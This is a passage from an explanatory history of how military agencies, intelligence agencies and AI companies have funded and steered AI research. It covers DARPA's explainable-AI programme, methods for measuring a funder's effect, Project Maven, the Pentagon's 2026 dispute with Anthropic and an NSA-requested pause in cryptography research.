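Research on explainable AI grew greatly. Jacovi's *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature* (2023) collected 5,199 papers, including many in medicine, psychology and law. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of selected conferences and journals, found five relevant papers from 2014 and three from 2015, then a steady rise from 2016.

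*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) gives DARPA much of the credit for making explainable AI a formal field. It also blames the agency for making explanations of black-box models the main goal and treating models that are understandable from the start as an afterthought. But DARPA's plan included such understandable models as one of its three approaches, so the agency's request cannot fully explain any neglect of them.

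The same paper wrongly lists LIME among the techniques that DARPA's programme funded. Ribeiro and colleagues posted their LIME paper in February 2016, six months before DARPA presented its plan and more than a year before the teams started. Gunning and Aha name LIME as one of the promising methods that already existed when DARPA designed the programme. LIME did have some military support, and its inventors thanked the Office of Naval Research and a research centre that DARPA helped to sponsor.

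*A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) traces the abbreviation XAI to a 2004 paper, though it repeats an earlier survey's view that DARPA made the term popular. Berkouk, Arfaoui and Pialat (2025), in *Why take an interest in the sociology of xAI science?*, support that view with a collection of more than 16,000 papers, in which "interpretability" was the usual term until words such as "explainability" gradually replaced it from 2016.

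European law is the main rival explanation for the growth. In 2016 the European Union adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts decisions that computers make about people without human involvement. That June, two months before DARPA's meeting with applicants, Goodman and Flaxman (2016) argued in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"* that the law would in effect let people demand an explanation of such decisions. They presented this as an opportunity for computer scientists.

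Lawyers disputed their reading. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) argued that the regulation contained no legally binding right to an explanation. The law could still have encouraged research, since companies unsure what a court would require had good reason to prepare. Berkouk and colleagues, writing for the French data protection authority, found that by 2017 researchers were citing the regulation as a motive.

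The spread of deep learning probably mattered more than either DARPA's programme or the European law. Doctors and banks were starting to use programs that nobody could interpret, and they would have wanted explanations without the Pentagon's prompting. Jacovi found that, outside computer science, the subject grew fastest in 2016, 2018 and 2021. DARPA's teams had not started work in 2016. The growth in 2018 came during DARPA's programme and in the year the European law took effect, so we can't tell from the timing which of them contributed to it.

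The twelve teams DARPA funded could have written only a small part of the literature on explainable AI, and interest continued to rise after their funding ended in 2021. In a sample of 1,521 papers, Shrinivasa, Swamy and colleagues found that the most were published in 2023 and 2024 (*A Bibliometric Analysis of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, 2026). Other researchers would probably have taken up the subject as a whole without DARPA. Its influence is easier to see in the field's name and in the large experiments with users, which few other sponsors would have organised.

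### Calls and awards in 2026

DARPA has revived the name Information Processing Techniques Office for the office that runs much of its AI research. Its general call for 2026 has a section on AI, in which DARPA asks for systems that use far less energy and that people can rely on to behave as intended. The vocabulary is changing again. DARPA's *About the Information Processing Techniques Office* states that the agency is adopting the term "super intelligence" to comply with an executive order.

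DARPA's *Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE)*, published in June 2026, calls for research on groups of AI systems that work together without a central controller. The military is probably interested because an enemy can jam the radio link between a group of drones and their headquarters. A company whose systems all run in its own data centre has less need for decentralised control.

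The same month, DARPA and the National Science Foundation announced a joint programme for universities. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) justifies it by arguing that industry neglects security problems with no immediate commercial use. SamSearch's *DARPA and NSF Launch AI Forge Program to Enhance National Security* lists interpretability, control and resistance to deliberate attack among the topics. Commercial laboratories also work on all three, so DARPA will have to find the parts they neglect. The agency is returning to interpretability five years after its explainable AI programme ended.

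In October the Pentagon announced $150 million in new MURI awards for basic research in many sciences, including AI. Newsroom America's *Department of War Awards $150 Million to 20 University Research Teams* (2026), which uses the Pentagon's new name, reports that researchers submitted 451 short outlines, called white papers. Reviewers narrowed these to 74 full proposals and chose 20 teams from 57 institutions. The average award is $7.5 million over five years.

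Only about 4% of the outlines (20 of 451) led to an award. The Army, Navy and Air Force research offices had set the topics in advance, so hundreds of groups tried to fit their ideas to military priorities and won no funding. Some were probably already working on these topics, while others may have changed their plans to compete. A call can therefore influence people who never receive the money, which a study of awards alone would miss.

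The Pentagon can also influence whom researchers work with. That month it ordered 30 universities to review their ties with foreign institutions or risk losing federal funding, and universities cut some of those ties in response (Peck, 2026, *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order*). Because the threat covered federal funding in general, the order could affect researchers who have never applied for a military grant.

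### Whether to take the money

Some AI researchers refuse all military funding. Benjamin Kuipers of the University of Michigan, who co-wrote a history of the robot Shakey, explained his refusal in a 2021 essay, *Why don't I take military funding?* Widder and colleagues cite the essay when discussing the distinctions researchers draw to decide which grants to accept. They think the distinction between basic and applied research is a poor guide, because the Pentagon funds both with the same goals.

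In *The implicated scientist*, Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia (2026) make a broader case for refusal. They argue that modern weapons use methods from ordinary AI research, and that AI researchers gain money and status from the competition to build these weapons. In their view, researchers are therefore "implicated" in the harm even if they never work on a weapon. They argue that taking military grants makes this worse by strengthening the ties through which knowledge and people move between universities and the armed forces.

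They recommend civilian government grants, charitable foundations and companies with an ethical mission instead of military funding. They point out that the Pentagon accounted for 95% of the potential value of federal AI spending in 2023, but that figure covers AI-related spending in general, so it is weak evidence that a university laboratory would find it almost impossible to refuse military money. For those who can't avoid such money, they suggest looking for ways to "sabotage" military aims through collective action. Many researchers who share their worries would object to accepting a grant on those terms.

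Universities usually defend military funding as a public service. When MIT and the Air Force set up a joint AI centre on campus in 2019, with $15 million from the Air Force, MIT's vice-president for research said it matched the university's "core value of service to the nation". An editorial in The Nation quotes her and complains that universities have welcomed such projects with almost no debate.

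*How Universities Shaped Artificial Intelligence to Support National Defense*, which Pyati wrote for the Association of American Universities, gives a fuller defence. The association's members receive much of this funding. Pyati argues that AI helps soldiers make faster decisions and come home safely, and that it grew out of research scientists did from curiosity, without military uses in mind. She gives neural networks as an example, and credits the Pentagon and two civilian agencies with supporting some of the work.

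Her history supports the view that military sponsors often left researchers free to follow their own interests. It also supports the critics' case, because it shows that curiosity-driven work can end up in weapons decades later. So can civilian-funded work, since the armed forces can read published papers. A researcher who refuses a military grant protects her choice of topics from military influence, but she still has little control over how others use the results.

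Explainable AI shows why the two sides can disagree about the same project. An operator who understands a weapon's mistakes may stop it from hitting the wrong target. But in a 2022 call quoted by Widder and colleagues, DARPA wanted trustworthy systems partly because trust was "key to DoD's success in adoption of autonomy". Research that makes each strike less likely to go wrong could also lead to more strikes. Researchers have a reason to help make such weapons safer if they believe the military will use them anyway, and a reason to refuse if they think distrust is holding the military back.

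The choice is also easier for some than for others. Carnegie Mellon gets 42% of its research funding from the Defense Department, and a student there may depend on a grant that a professor accepted years earlier. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia acknowledge that tenured professors have much more freedom to refuse than young researchers, and that foreign students may face extra risks if they protest.

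## Studies that try to measure a funder's effect on research

Historians of AI have mostly judged case by case what would have happened without the funding. Economists try to estimate this by comparing people who received money with similar people who did not. Most of the studies closest to this topic are about other subjects, such as medicine or small defence contractors, so their results may not all apply to AI.

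### Before and after, with and without money

The usual starting point is a method called *difference-in-differences*. It takes the change among funded researchers and subtracts the change among unfunded ones over the same period:

effect = (funded after − funded before) − (unfunded after − unfunded before)

The subtraction removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as faster computers. Suppose an agency starts a programme on lip-reading by computer. These invented numbers are papers per year on the subject:

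| | Three years before | Start of programme | Three years after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funded laboratories | 20 | 40 | 70 |
| Unfunded laboratories | 20 | 20 | 30 |

The formula gives (70 − 40) − (30 − 20) = 20, so the programme seems to have added 20 papers a year.

That answer assumes *parallel trends*, meaning that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the money. The first column suggests they would not have. In the three years before the agency paid anything, the laboratories it later chose added 20 papers and the others added none. If the chosen laboratories had kept gaining on the others at that rate, they would have reached 70 papers without the programme. The agency picked laboratories that were already turning to lip-reading, so the formula counts the results of that selection as an effect of the funding.

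When an agency deliberately picks neglected subjects, the opposite error occurs, and its funding appears to have less effect than it did. If the funded laboratories had been about to give up research on lip-reading, for example, the programme could have had a large effect even though their output stayed flat.

Difference-in-differences also fails if the programme influences the unfunded group. For example, some laboratories without DARPA's money entered its speech tests. The method would treat their work on the tests as something that would have happened without the programme, and subtract it from the estimated effect.

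### Targeted calls in Sweden

Mancuso and Broström (2023), in *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention*, used this method to test whether targeted calls change what scientists study. The Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research, which funds science, engineering and medicine, gave them the records of 21 calls from 2011 to 2018. The calls drew 1,234 applications, and 152 won. For comparison, they found scientists in the same fields who had similar careers and publications but had not applied.

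A computer program scored how closely each scientist's paper titles and abstracts matched the text of the call, from five years before it to five years after. After the call, applicants moved towards its topic by 0.12 standard deviations more than non-applicants did, a small difference relative to the spread of the scores. Losing applicants moved almost as far as winners, and the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

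Mancuso and Broström had expected the winners to move further. They suggest that writing a proposal gives people ideas and collaborators, which they keep even if the foundation turns them down. They cite a Swiss study with similar results, in which applicants for interdisciplinary grants, whether or not they won, later published more than comparable scientists who had not applied. If this is right, a call for proposals can influence many more researchers than it funds, perhaps including the hundreds of groups that won nothing in the Pentagon's 2026 MURI competition.

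But the applicants may have applied because they already planned to take up the topic. Mancuso and Broström found that applicants and non-applicants had followed parallel trends before each call, but this does little to rule that out, because plans don't show up in publications until later. The matching alone would also make the earlier trends look alike, because it selected non-applicants whose work had been about as close to the call as the applicants' work in each of the five previous years.

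Under either explanation, the money itself plays little role. But some rejected applicants may have found other sponsors, and with only 152 winning applications, the study could have missed a modest effect. DARPA might keep the researchers it funds closer to the topic than a Swedish foundation does, because DARPA's managers set milestones and can end a project that strays.

### The price of changing topic

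The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) lets most applicants choose their own subject, but it also publishes calls for proposals on specific subjects, with money set aside for them. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) used these calls to estimate how much it costs to get scientists to change what they study.

Myers scored how similar each call was to each scientist's earlier publications. He then modelled the decision to apply as depending on this similarity, the money on offer and the expected number of competitors. If a scientist is equally likely to apply to a familiar call with a small budget and an unfamiliar one with a large budget, the difference between the budgets is the extra money needed to attract that scientist to the unfamiliar topic.

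To get a scientist to change direction by one standard deviation, the NIH would have to offer about four times as much money. The abstract of an earlier draft, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put this at an extra $1 million a year and called the change "qualitatively small". In the online appendix, Myers gives the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine on monkeys. A change of this size is roughly the difference between her next testing a dengue vaccine on monkeys and her next working on a DNA vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV.

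When deciding whether to apply for funding, scientists responded much more to a call's topic than to its budget. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the 1% of scientists whose work was closest to the topic had about 100 times the effect on applying as being at the 80th percentile of closeness. Most people who answer a targeted call therefore already work on something close to it.

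According to Mancuso and Broström, Myers also found that scientists who won targeted grants at first published work close to the topic of the call, but moved away from it again after a few years.

The way the NIH chooses its topics could bias these estimates in either direction. Staff told Myers that they use targeted calls to fill gaps, and the director of the National Institute of Mental Health wrote of wanting to "open up fields that have been relatively neglected". Scientists may have avoided those fields for good reasons, in which case the estimates would overstate how hard it is to get scientists to change topics. Congress also asks for research on particular diseases, often after lobbying, and earlier work found more lobbying where the scientific opportunities were better. Scientists would need less persuasion to study those diseases, so the estimates could instead understate the difficulty.

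The fourfold figure is not a reliable estimate for AI. Medical researchers often need new equipment to change topic, and a single piece can cost more than $100,000. An AI laboratory can often use the same computers and download different data. SRI replaced its program for extracting facts from news reports between one year's test and the next. Changing topic has probably been cheaper in AI, so a funder could steer more researchers with the same money.

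The finding that researchers mostly apply for funding close to their existing work is more likely to hold. It fits the Pentagon's first face recognition programme, which gave most of its contracts to researchers already working on the subject.

### Just above and just below the funding line

A stronger design compares proposals that narrowly won funding with proposals that narrowly lost. Suppose reviewers score 100 proposals and the agency can afford 30. If the 30th scored 71.2 and the 31st scored 71.1, little except luck separates them. Proposals on fashionable topics are about as likely to fall just below the cutoff as just above it. So if the narrow winners later do something different from the narrow losers, the money is probably the reason. Economists call this design a *regression discontinuity*. It measures the effect of money only for proposals near the cutoff, so it can't be used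 to estimate what the top-ranked applicants would have done without a grant.

The design requires records of rejected proposals and an agency that mostly follows reviewers' scores. If officials sometimes overrule the scores, economists can adjust for that, as long as a proposal just above the cutoff is still clearly more likely to be funded than one just below it. Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues point out in *Funding Breakthrough Research* (2018) that DARPA's programme managers can choose projects without consulting outside reviewers. Azoulay and colleagues also knew of no academic researchers whom DARPA had allowed into its internal archives other than Roland and Shiman, the historians of Strategic Computing.

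The records of ARPA-E, an energy research agency modelled on DARPA, give some idea of what the DARPA records might contain. ARPA-E collects scores from outside reviewers but lets its managers overrule them. Researchers with access to its data found that about half of the projects it funded between 2009 and 2015 would have been rejected if the decisions had depended on the scores alone.

Managers have this freedom because review panels tend to mark down unusual ideas. But a manager may also favour a proposal because its topic is about to grow quickly. Comparing winners with losers would then again confuse selection with steering.

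Azoulay and colleagues see another obstacle to judging such agencies. DARPA hopes for rare breakthroughs, and one success may justify many failures, so a count of papers or patents over a few years can miss the most important results. This is less of a problem when measuring only whether researchers changed topic, since their next few papers show that.

A few people have compared researchers funded by DARPA with others without using a funding line. One study cited by Azoulay and colleagues found that MIT researchers with DARPA money were more likely to form new kinds of collaboration than those funded by other agencies. DARPA's managers try to bring strangers together, so they may have caused this. They may also have picked people who liked working with strangers.

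### Air Force topics, specified and open

In one funding line of the Air Force's programme for small companies, independent evaluators score each proposal's technology, team and commercial prospects, and the Air Force funds the proposals with the highest totals until the money runs out. It never publishes the losers' names or the scores. Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2024), in *Opening up Military Innovation*, could use this information because Jason Rathje worked for the Air Force and Sabrina Howell served as an unpaid government employee. The scores for several years were still missing because someone had accidentally destroyed them.

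The programme traditionally asked for specific products, such as a replacement for the silver paint on advanced aircraft. In 2018 the Air Force added "Open" competitions, in which a company could propose any technology it thought the service might need. Both kinds of competition ran at the same time and used the same scoring process. Howell and colleagues studied 2,283 companies that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won such an award.

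Winning an Open award raised a company's chance of later getting an ordinary military contract by 11.4 percentage points, of attracting venture capital by 12 points, and of obtaining a patent by 8.9 points. Awards on a specified topic were worth about $150,000, compared with about $50,000 for Open awards, but winning one had no positive effect on any of these outcomes. It did make a company more likely to win further small-business awards, so some firms seem to have come to rely on these awards for income.

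Open competitions attracted somewhat different applicants, with more firms from places such as Silicon Valley. To test whether this explained the result, Howell and colleagues looked at companies that had earlier applied for specified topics, and found that Open awards helped them too. Some specified topics were vaguer than others, and winning one of the vaguer ones did increase patenting. The freedom to propose an idea therefore seems to have helped in itself.

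Some of these measures favour the Open awards, because a product specified by the military, such as a new aircraft coating, may have no civilian buyers and so give investors little reason to fund it. But the specified awards did not lead to more military contracts either, even though the military had asked for the products.

In an Open competition, the Air Force invites companies to offer what they are already developing, which is close to selection. When it specifies a topic, it is trying to steer them. The results suggest that the Air Force got more from selection, which fits Jack Schwartz's view in the late 1980s that DARPA should back research that was already making progress. The results probably apply to companies that sell AI to the military, but they are weaker evidence about university laboratories, which do not depend on selling products. Howell and colleagues also did not measure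 whether either kind of award changed what a company worked on, so specified topics could have succeeded in steering companies, but towards work that nobody wanted.

### Defence money and private research

Government money might reduce private research if companies use it for work they would have paid for themselves. Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019) tested this in *The Intellectual Spoils of War*, using data on industries in many rich countries and on individual French firms.

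Here too, governments may give more to industries that are already growing. Moretti and colleagues therefore used changes in *predicted* defence research spending, to isolate the part of the spending unrelated to an industry's prospects. For example, if aircraft makers usually get a large share of a country's defence research money, a war scare that raises the total will bring them more of it, whether or not they have promising ideas that year. If their own research spending then also rises, the public money is the likely cause.

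On average, a 10% increase in government-funded research led companies to spend 5% to 6% more of their own money on research. In a hypothetical industry where the government spends $1 billion on research and companies spend $4 billion, an extra $100 million from the government would lead companies to spend an extra $200 million to $240 million. Private research in the same industry also rose in other countries.

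This makes it less likely that military money simply replaced private money in AI, although an average across industries may not hold for any one of them. The study measured how much companies spent, not what they studied, so it can't show whether defence money pulled them towards military problems. It also doesn't test whether one public agency crowds out another, as Licklider feared ARPA's computing budget was doing to the Office of Naval Research.

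*Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023) comes closer to AI by studying Chinese face recognition companies. It compares contracts from public security agencies that could collect a lot of surveillance video with contracts from agencies that could collect little. It uses triple differences, which adds another comparison to difference-in-differences. Companies that won the data-rich contracts went on to develop significantly more commercial software.

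These companies gained from the data as well as the fee, so a study that counts only money could underestimate a government's influence on AI. American agencies have also supplied data, through the Linguistic Data Consortium and IARPA's face collections, but they gave much of it to outsiders too. The Chinese result therefore suggests that government data can be valuable, but it doesn't show how much the American collections changed research.

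### Linking AI papers to their funders

Applying these methods to AI research would require linking papers to their funding. The 2012 study of computational linguistics tracked authors as they moved between topics but did not record who funded them. The study of Pentagon grant calls covered what officials asked for but not who received the grants.

Authors usually thank their sponsors at the end of a paper, and the government publishes many of its awards. A researcher could use these acknowledgments and award records to find when each author first received DARPA money, then compare that author's topics before and after the funding with those of similar authors who never received any.

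Acknowledgements are an imperfect record, however. The first paper on ALVINN, the network that steered Carnegie Mellon's van, credited three agencies, and a reader can't tell which of them paid for the idea. An author may thank an agency for a student's salary on a project the agency never asked for. Unsuccessful applicants have no grant to acknowledge, although the Swedish study suggests that a call for proposals may influence them as much as it influences the winners.

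The Pentagon has better data because it knows which MURI proposals were rejected. Economists could compare what narrow winners and narrow losers later published if the military research offices released the reviewers' scores for several years of competitions, and if the offices had mostly followed those scores when choosing winners. The 20 awards of 2026 are too few for a reliable answer, but the programme makes new awards every year.

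## Commercial laboratories compared with military funders

DARPA's whole budget for the 2026 fiscal year was about $4.3 billion, which had to cover aircraft, electronics and biology as well as AI. In November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raised about $81 billion by selling shares to the public, nearly 19 times as much. The comparison is rough, because DARPA gets a new budget every year and Anthropic needs much of its money to run its products. Even so, a military agency can no longer influence AI research just by being the richest sponsor.

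### How companies overtook the Pentagon

Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson (2023), in *The growing influence of industry in AI research*, tracked industry's role through people, computing power and results. The share of new AI PhDs who took jobs in industry rose from about 21% in 2004 to almost 70% in 2020. Companies built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021, by which time their models were on average 29 times the size of those from universities. Model size is a rough guide to computing power, because larger networks take more calculations to train.

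The share of papers with at least one company author rose more slowly, from about 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020, so universities still wrote most of the literature. But companies, alone or with universities, held the top score on leading benchmarks 62% of the time before 2017 and 91% of the time from 2020.

Ahmed and colleagues also reported that US civilian agencies allocated $1.5 billion to AI in 2021, while companies worldwide spent more than $340 billion. The company figure covers much more than research, and the government figure excludes defence. Adding DARPA's entire budget, then under $4 billion, would barely narrow the gap.

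Companies have kept their lead since. Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly survey of the field, found that companies produced nearly 90% of the notable models released in 2024.

Most of this change came after AlexNet's success in 2012, and a cut in military funding did not cause it. Deep networks improved as they grew, and companies that could earn money from better search or translation had a reason to pay for larger ones. Neil Thompson told MIT Sloan that one might worry academics "would get priced out", and said his research showed this happening.

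Some people concerned with national security also worry about consolidation in the AI industry. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry* notes that in 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, which advised Congress and the president, concluded that "consolidation of the AI industry threatens U.S. technological competitiveness". Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission.

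### What companies control

A defence agency sets a problem, tests the results and decides whether to renew the grant. Researchers who don't want the money can ignore the call for proposals. Companies also give grants, but they can influence researchers who never apply for one.

Computing power is the clearest example of how resources shape what researchers study. Suppose a company has 8,000 chips and a university laboratory has eight. An experiment that takes the company one day would take the university 1,000 days, so the university's researchers will probably study something smaller. They might examine a model the company has already released, but then the company's choices limit what they can find out. ARPA's computers had a similar effect in the 1960s, when they made large programs practical at only a few laboratories.

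Much of the field uses free software from companies, such as Google's TensorFlow and Facebook's PyTorch. These tools make it easy to build and train neural networks but give little help with very different methods. Companies also have data that others lack, such as the users' photographs Facebook used to train its face recognition network, whereas DARPA and IARPA gave away many of their datasets.

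Companies influence students through the jobs they offer. A student who hopes to work on large language models has a reason to write a thesis about them, even if a government grant pays for it. Once hired, the graduate may have little choice of subject. An employer can assign a topic, which steers research more directly than any solicitation does.

Finally, a company can decide not to publish. When OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released its GPT-4 model in 2023, its technical report left out the model's size and how the company had trained it. By contrast, participants in DARPA's speech tests had to explain their methods to their rivals at a workshop. Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to build on a company's work, but it may also leave those outsiders freer to try a different approach.

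### Studies of corporate influence

*A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger and colleagues, 2020) tested whether AI researchers were concentrating on fewer subjects. It took papers from an online archive where researchers post their work before publication, sorted them into topics by the words in their abstracts, and measured how evenly they were spread across the topics.

A simple measure of this kind is the chance that two papers picked at random are about different topics:

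diversity = 1 − (sum of the squares of each topic's share)

If four topics each have 25% of the papers, diversity is 1 − 4 × 0.25² = 0.75. If one topic grows to 70% and the others shrink to 10% each, diversity falls to 1 − (0.7² + 3 × 0.1²) = 0.48. Klinger and colleagues used several measures, including some that also account for how closely related the topics are.

"A Narrowing of AI Research?" found that the diversity of research topics rose when deep learning first spread, then levelled off and perhaps began to fall. Companies studied a narrower range of topics than universities and public laboratories. They concentrated on language, computer vision and information retrieval, and did less work on health and on the social effects of AI. Elite American universities that often worked with companies also had a relatively narrow range, while smaller institutions seemed to help preserve variety.

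Intelligence agencies had already funded the three subjects that companies favoured, through programmes such as TIPSTER and Janus. Search engine users and intelligence analysts, for example, both need to find the right document among millions. The move from government to company money may therefore have changed the field's topics less than one might expect.

Klinger and colleagues later found that papers involving companies also receive about twice as many citations as others, according to *Who is leading in AI?* (2023). The extra citations could come from better research, larger models or a famous name.

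*Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (Meding and Hagendorff, 2020) examined almost 11,000 papers from three leading conferences over five years. On average, companies published on increasingly popular topics about two years before universities did. This could mean that companies started the trends, or that they hired the people who were about to start them. The study also found that company papers gave no less attention to social impact than academic ones. This seems to conflict with Klinger and colleagues' results, but the two studies used different papers and measures, so both could be right.

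A third group looked at what researchers value. Birhane (2022), in *Automating Ambiguity*, describes how she and her colleagues read 100 of the most cited papers from two machine learning conferences, half from 2008 and 2009 and half from 2018 and 2019. They marked every value that more than 3,500 sentences expressed, such as accuracy, novelty or fairness. Two people marked 40% of the papers independently, and their agreement had a *kappa* of 0.61:

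kappa = (actual agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If the two would have agreed half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.61 means they agreed about 80% of the time. That is respectable for such a subjective task, but it leaves room for doubt about individual sentences.

Performance was the most common value, and 96% of the papers promoted it. Only 15% explained how the work related to a need in society, and 1% discussed possible harm. Over the same ten years, the share of papers with a company author rose from 24% to 55%. The share with corporate ties, through either an author or funding, rose from 45% to 79%.

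DARPA's tests and other benchmarks had made it normal to score systems well before 2008, so companies did not necessarily teach researchers to prize performance. The sample also contains only highly cited papers. If companies' work is cited more, they would appear in it more often even if their share of all research had stayed the same.

In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) compared technology companies with the tobacco industry, arguing that both used academic funding to look responsible, influence universities and find sympathetic professors. To see how common such funding was, they searched the published CVs of 135 AI professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. They could determine the funding of 83, and 48 of those (58%) had received money from at least one of 14 large technology companies.

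### One standard for both kinds of funder

Counting the recipients of a funder's money gives only weak evidence that the funder steered research. In the late 1960s ARPA paid for most AI research at MIT and Stanford, so a similar count there would probably have been well above 58%. If 58% proves that Google steered AI, then ARPA steered it more. But the researchers had chosen many of their problems before ARPA existed, and Google may also have funded work that researchers already wanted to do.

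The studies of research topics have a similar weakness. Klinger and colleagues found that universities that work closely with companies study a narrower range of topics, but companies may choose to work with universities that already share their interests. The 2012 study of the government's language tests also had no comparison group.

Lawsuits forced tobacco companies to release internal documents, which showed that they had funded research to create doubt about the dangers of smoking. Researchers have no comparable archive for the technology companies. Military funders have left a better public record of what they wanted, in solicitations, budget requests and interviews with former officials, so it is easier to determine whether they steered research.

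A few military cases, such as SRI's switch to simple word patterns for the Message Understanding Conferences, provide stronger evidence than anything in these studies of companies. To get equally good evidence about a company, researchers would need its list of rejected grant applicants, so that they could compare applicants who narrowly missed a grant with those who narrowly won one.

By that strict standard, the case against corporate grants is unproven. The case that companies influence research through employment and computing power is stronger. If most new graduates work for companies and only companies can train the largest models, the field would probably study different things under other employers. Koch and Peterson similarly conclude that companies have replaced government as the strongest outside influence.

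### Project Maven and the 2025 contracts

As companies took the lead, the Pentagon increasingly became their customer. It set up Project Maven in 2017 to find vehicles, people and other objects in drone video, and Google supplied some of the software. Thousands of Google employees signed a letter asking the company to leave the project. In June 2018 Google told its staff it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

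Project Maven mostly applied existing object recognition methods, so there is little sign that it changed what Google's researchers studied. Google withdrew under pressure from its employees, but other companies took over the work, and the data analysis company Palantir now supplies the Maven Smart System to the armed forces.

Google dropped its pledge on weapons in early 2025. That July, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI each signed a similar Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of documents that The Intercept, a news site, obtained by suing the government. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses including logistics, intelligence and "warfighting". These prototypes became the basis of AI tools on the Pentagon's classified networks.

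Together the contracts could pay $800 million, more than universities received for their DARPA work in 2020. The money was modest for the companies. Anthropic could receive up to $200 million, about 0.25% of what it later raised from shareholders. The documents also show that the Pentagon expected the companies to help decide how it would use their technology, so the companies and the Pentagon influenced each other.

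Companies train their models to refuse some requests, and deciding which to refuse is part of their safety research. In *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, Biddle (2026) reported on a document in which the Pentagon asked OpenAI for a tool with "minimal refusal rates". If OpenAI had agreed, its engineers would have had to train or adjust a model to suit a military customer.

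Whether OpenAI agreed to the wording is disputed. According to a summary of the article by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), OpenAI said that the document was an early draft, that it had rejected the wording and that the signed contract left it out. The Pentagon said that none of its current contracts with OpenAI contained the phrase. But The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and a government lawyer confirmed that this one was in force, then withdrew the confirmation a few hours later. The document is good evidence of what the Pentagon wanted, but it doesn't reliably show what OpenAI built.

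### The dispute over Anthropic's limits

Anthropic let the Pentagon use Claude, but its contract prohibited two uses. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a later court opinion, lists them as "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused.

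In early March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The decision also barred other companies from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. This ban gave the Pentagon more power over Anthropic than its funding did, because losing a $200 million contract would not have hurt the company much, but the ban could drive away customers throughout the defence industry.

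Officials justified the ban partly on the grounds that an AI company can retrain its model after selling it. A company that sells an aircraft cannot easily change what it does after the sale. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not do what the military needed (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

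The Pentagon had used two different laws against Anthropic, and the courts ruled differently on them. In August a federal judge in California called one designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September Katsas and one other appeals judge in Washington upheld the second designation, and a third judge dissented. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. In late November Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to one, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

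Meanwhile, the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work with Claude to other models by 10 September, Under Secretary Emil Michael told reporters. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes his view that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute. Michael also said that users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT. Another official, who asked not to be named, paid for Claude at home and said that it took 20 minutes there to do what took four hours on government systems, partly because those systems did not allow AI agents.

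The Pentagon did not get Anthropic to drop its limits. It may have more influence on the companies that replaced Anthropic, since they have seen the possible consequences of refusing. That influence would be hard to detect, because a company that quietly decides not to study or build a restriction leaves no solicitation or grant for historians to find.

### The cryptography request

In late 2026 an intelligence agency went further and asked companies to stop a line of research. Cryptography protects messages and payments by scrambling them so that only someone with the right key can read them. The National Security Agency (NSA) works to break foreign codes and helps protect American ones.

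In a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI reported that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses do not affect the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers, and the companies said there was no immediate threat to the public. They had told the government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods.

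The joint statement did not mention a pause. But *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Geo News, cites two unnamed people who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused such research at the NSA's request. They said Google's work nearly stopped in November, and one said Anthropic paused in October. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) confirms that the Trump administration asked for a pause but writes that it is unclear whether every company complied.

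If the two sources are right, the agency clearly steered research it had not paid for, by getting companies to stop work they were already doing. It is also easier to judge what would have happened without the agency than what would have happened without a grant, because the researchers had recent results and good reason to continue.

The companies might have slowed down anyway, since they did not want to help criminals attack the internet. The government making the request also had other ways to pressure them. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. A company that hopes to release its next model has good reason to cooperate, even if no law requires it.

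The NSA is considering lasting rules under which AI industry researchers might need a security clearance for sensitive work on cryptography and the agency might see important findings first, according to Reuters' sources. Reuters could not establish whether these would be legal requirements or who would enforce them. The rules would affect who does the research as well as what it covers, because many of the companies' experts are foreigners, and some could lose access to their own results.

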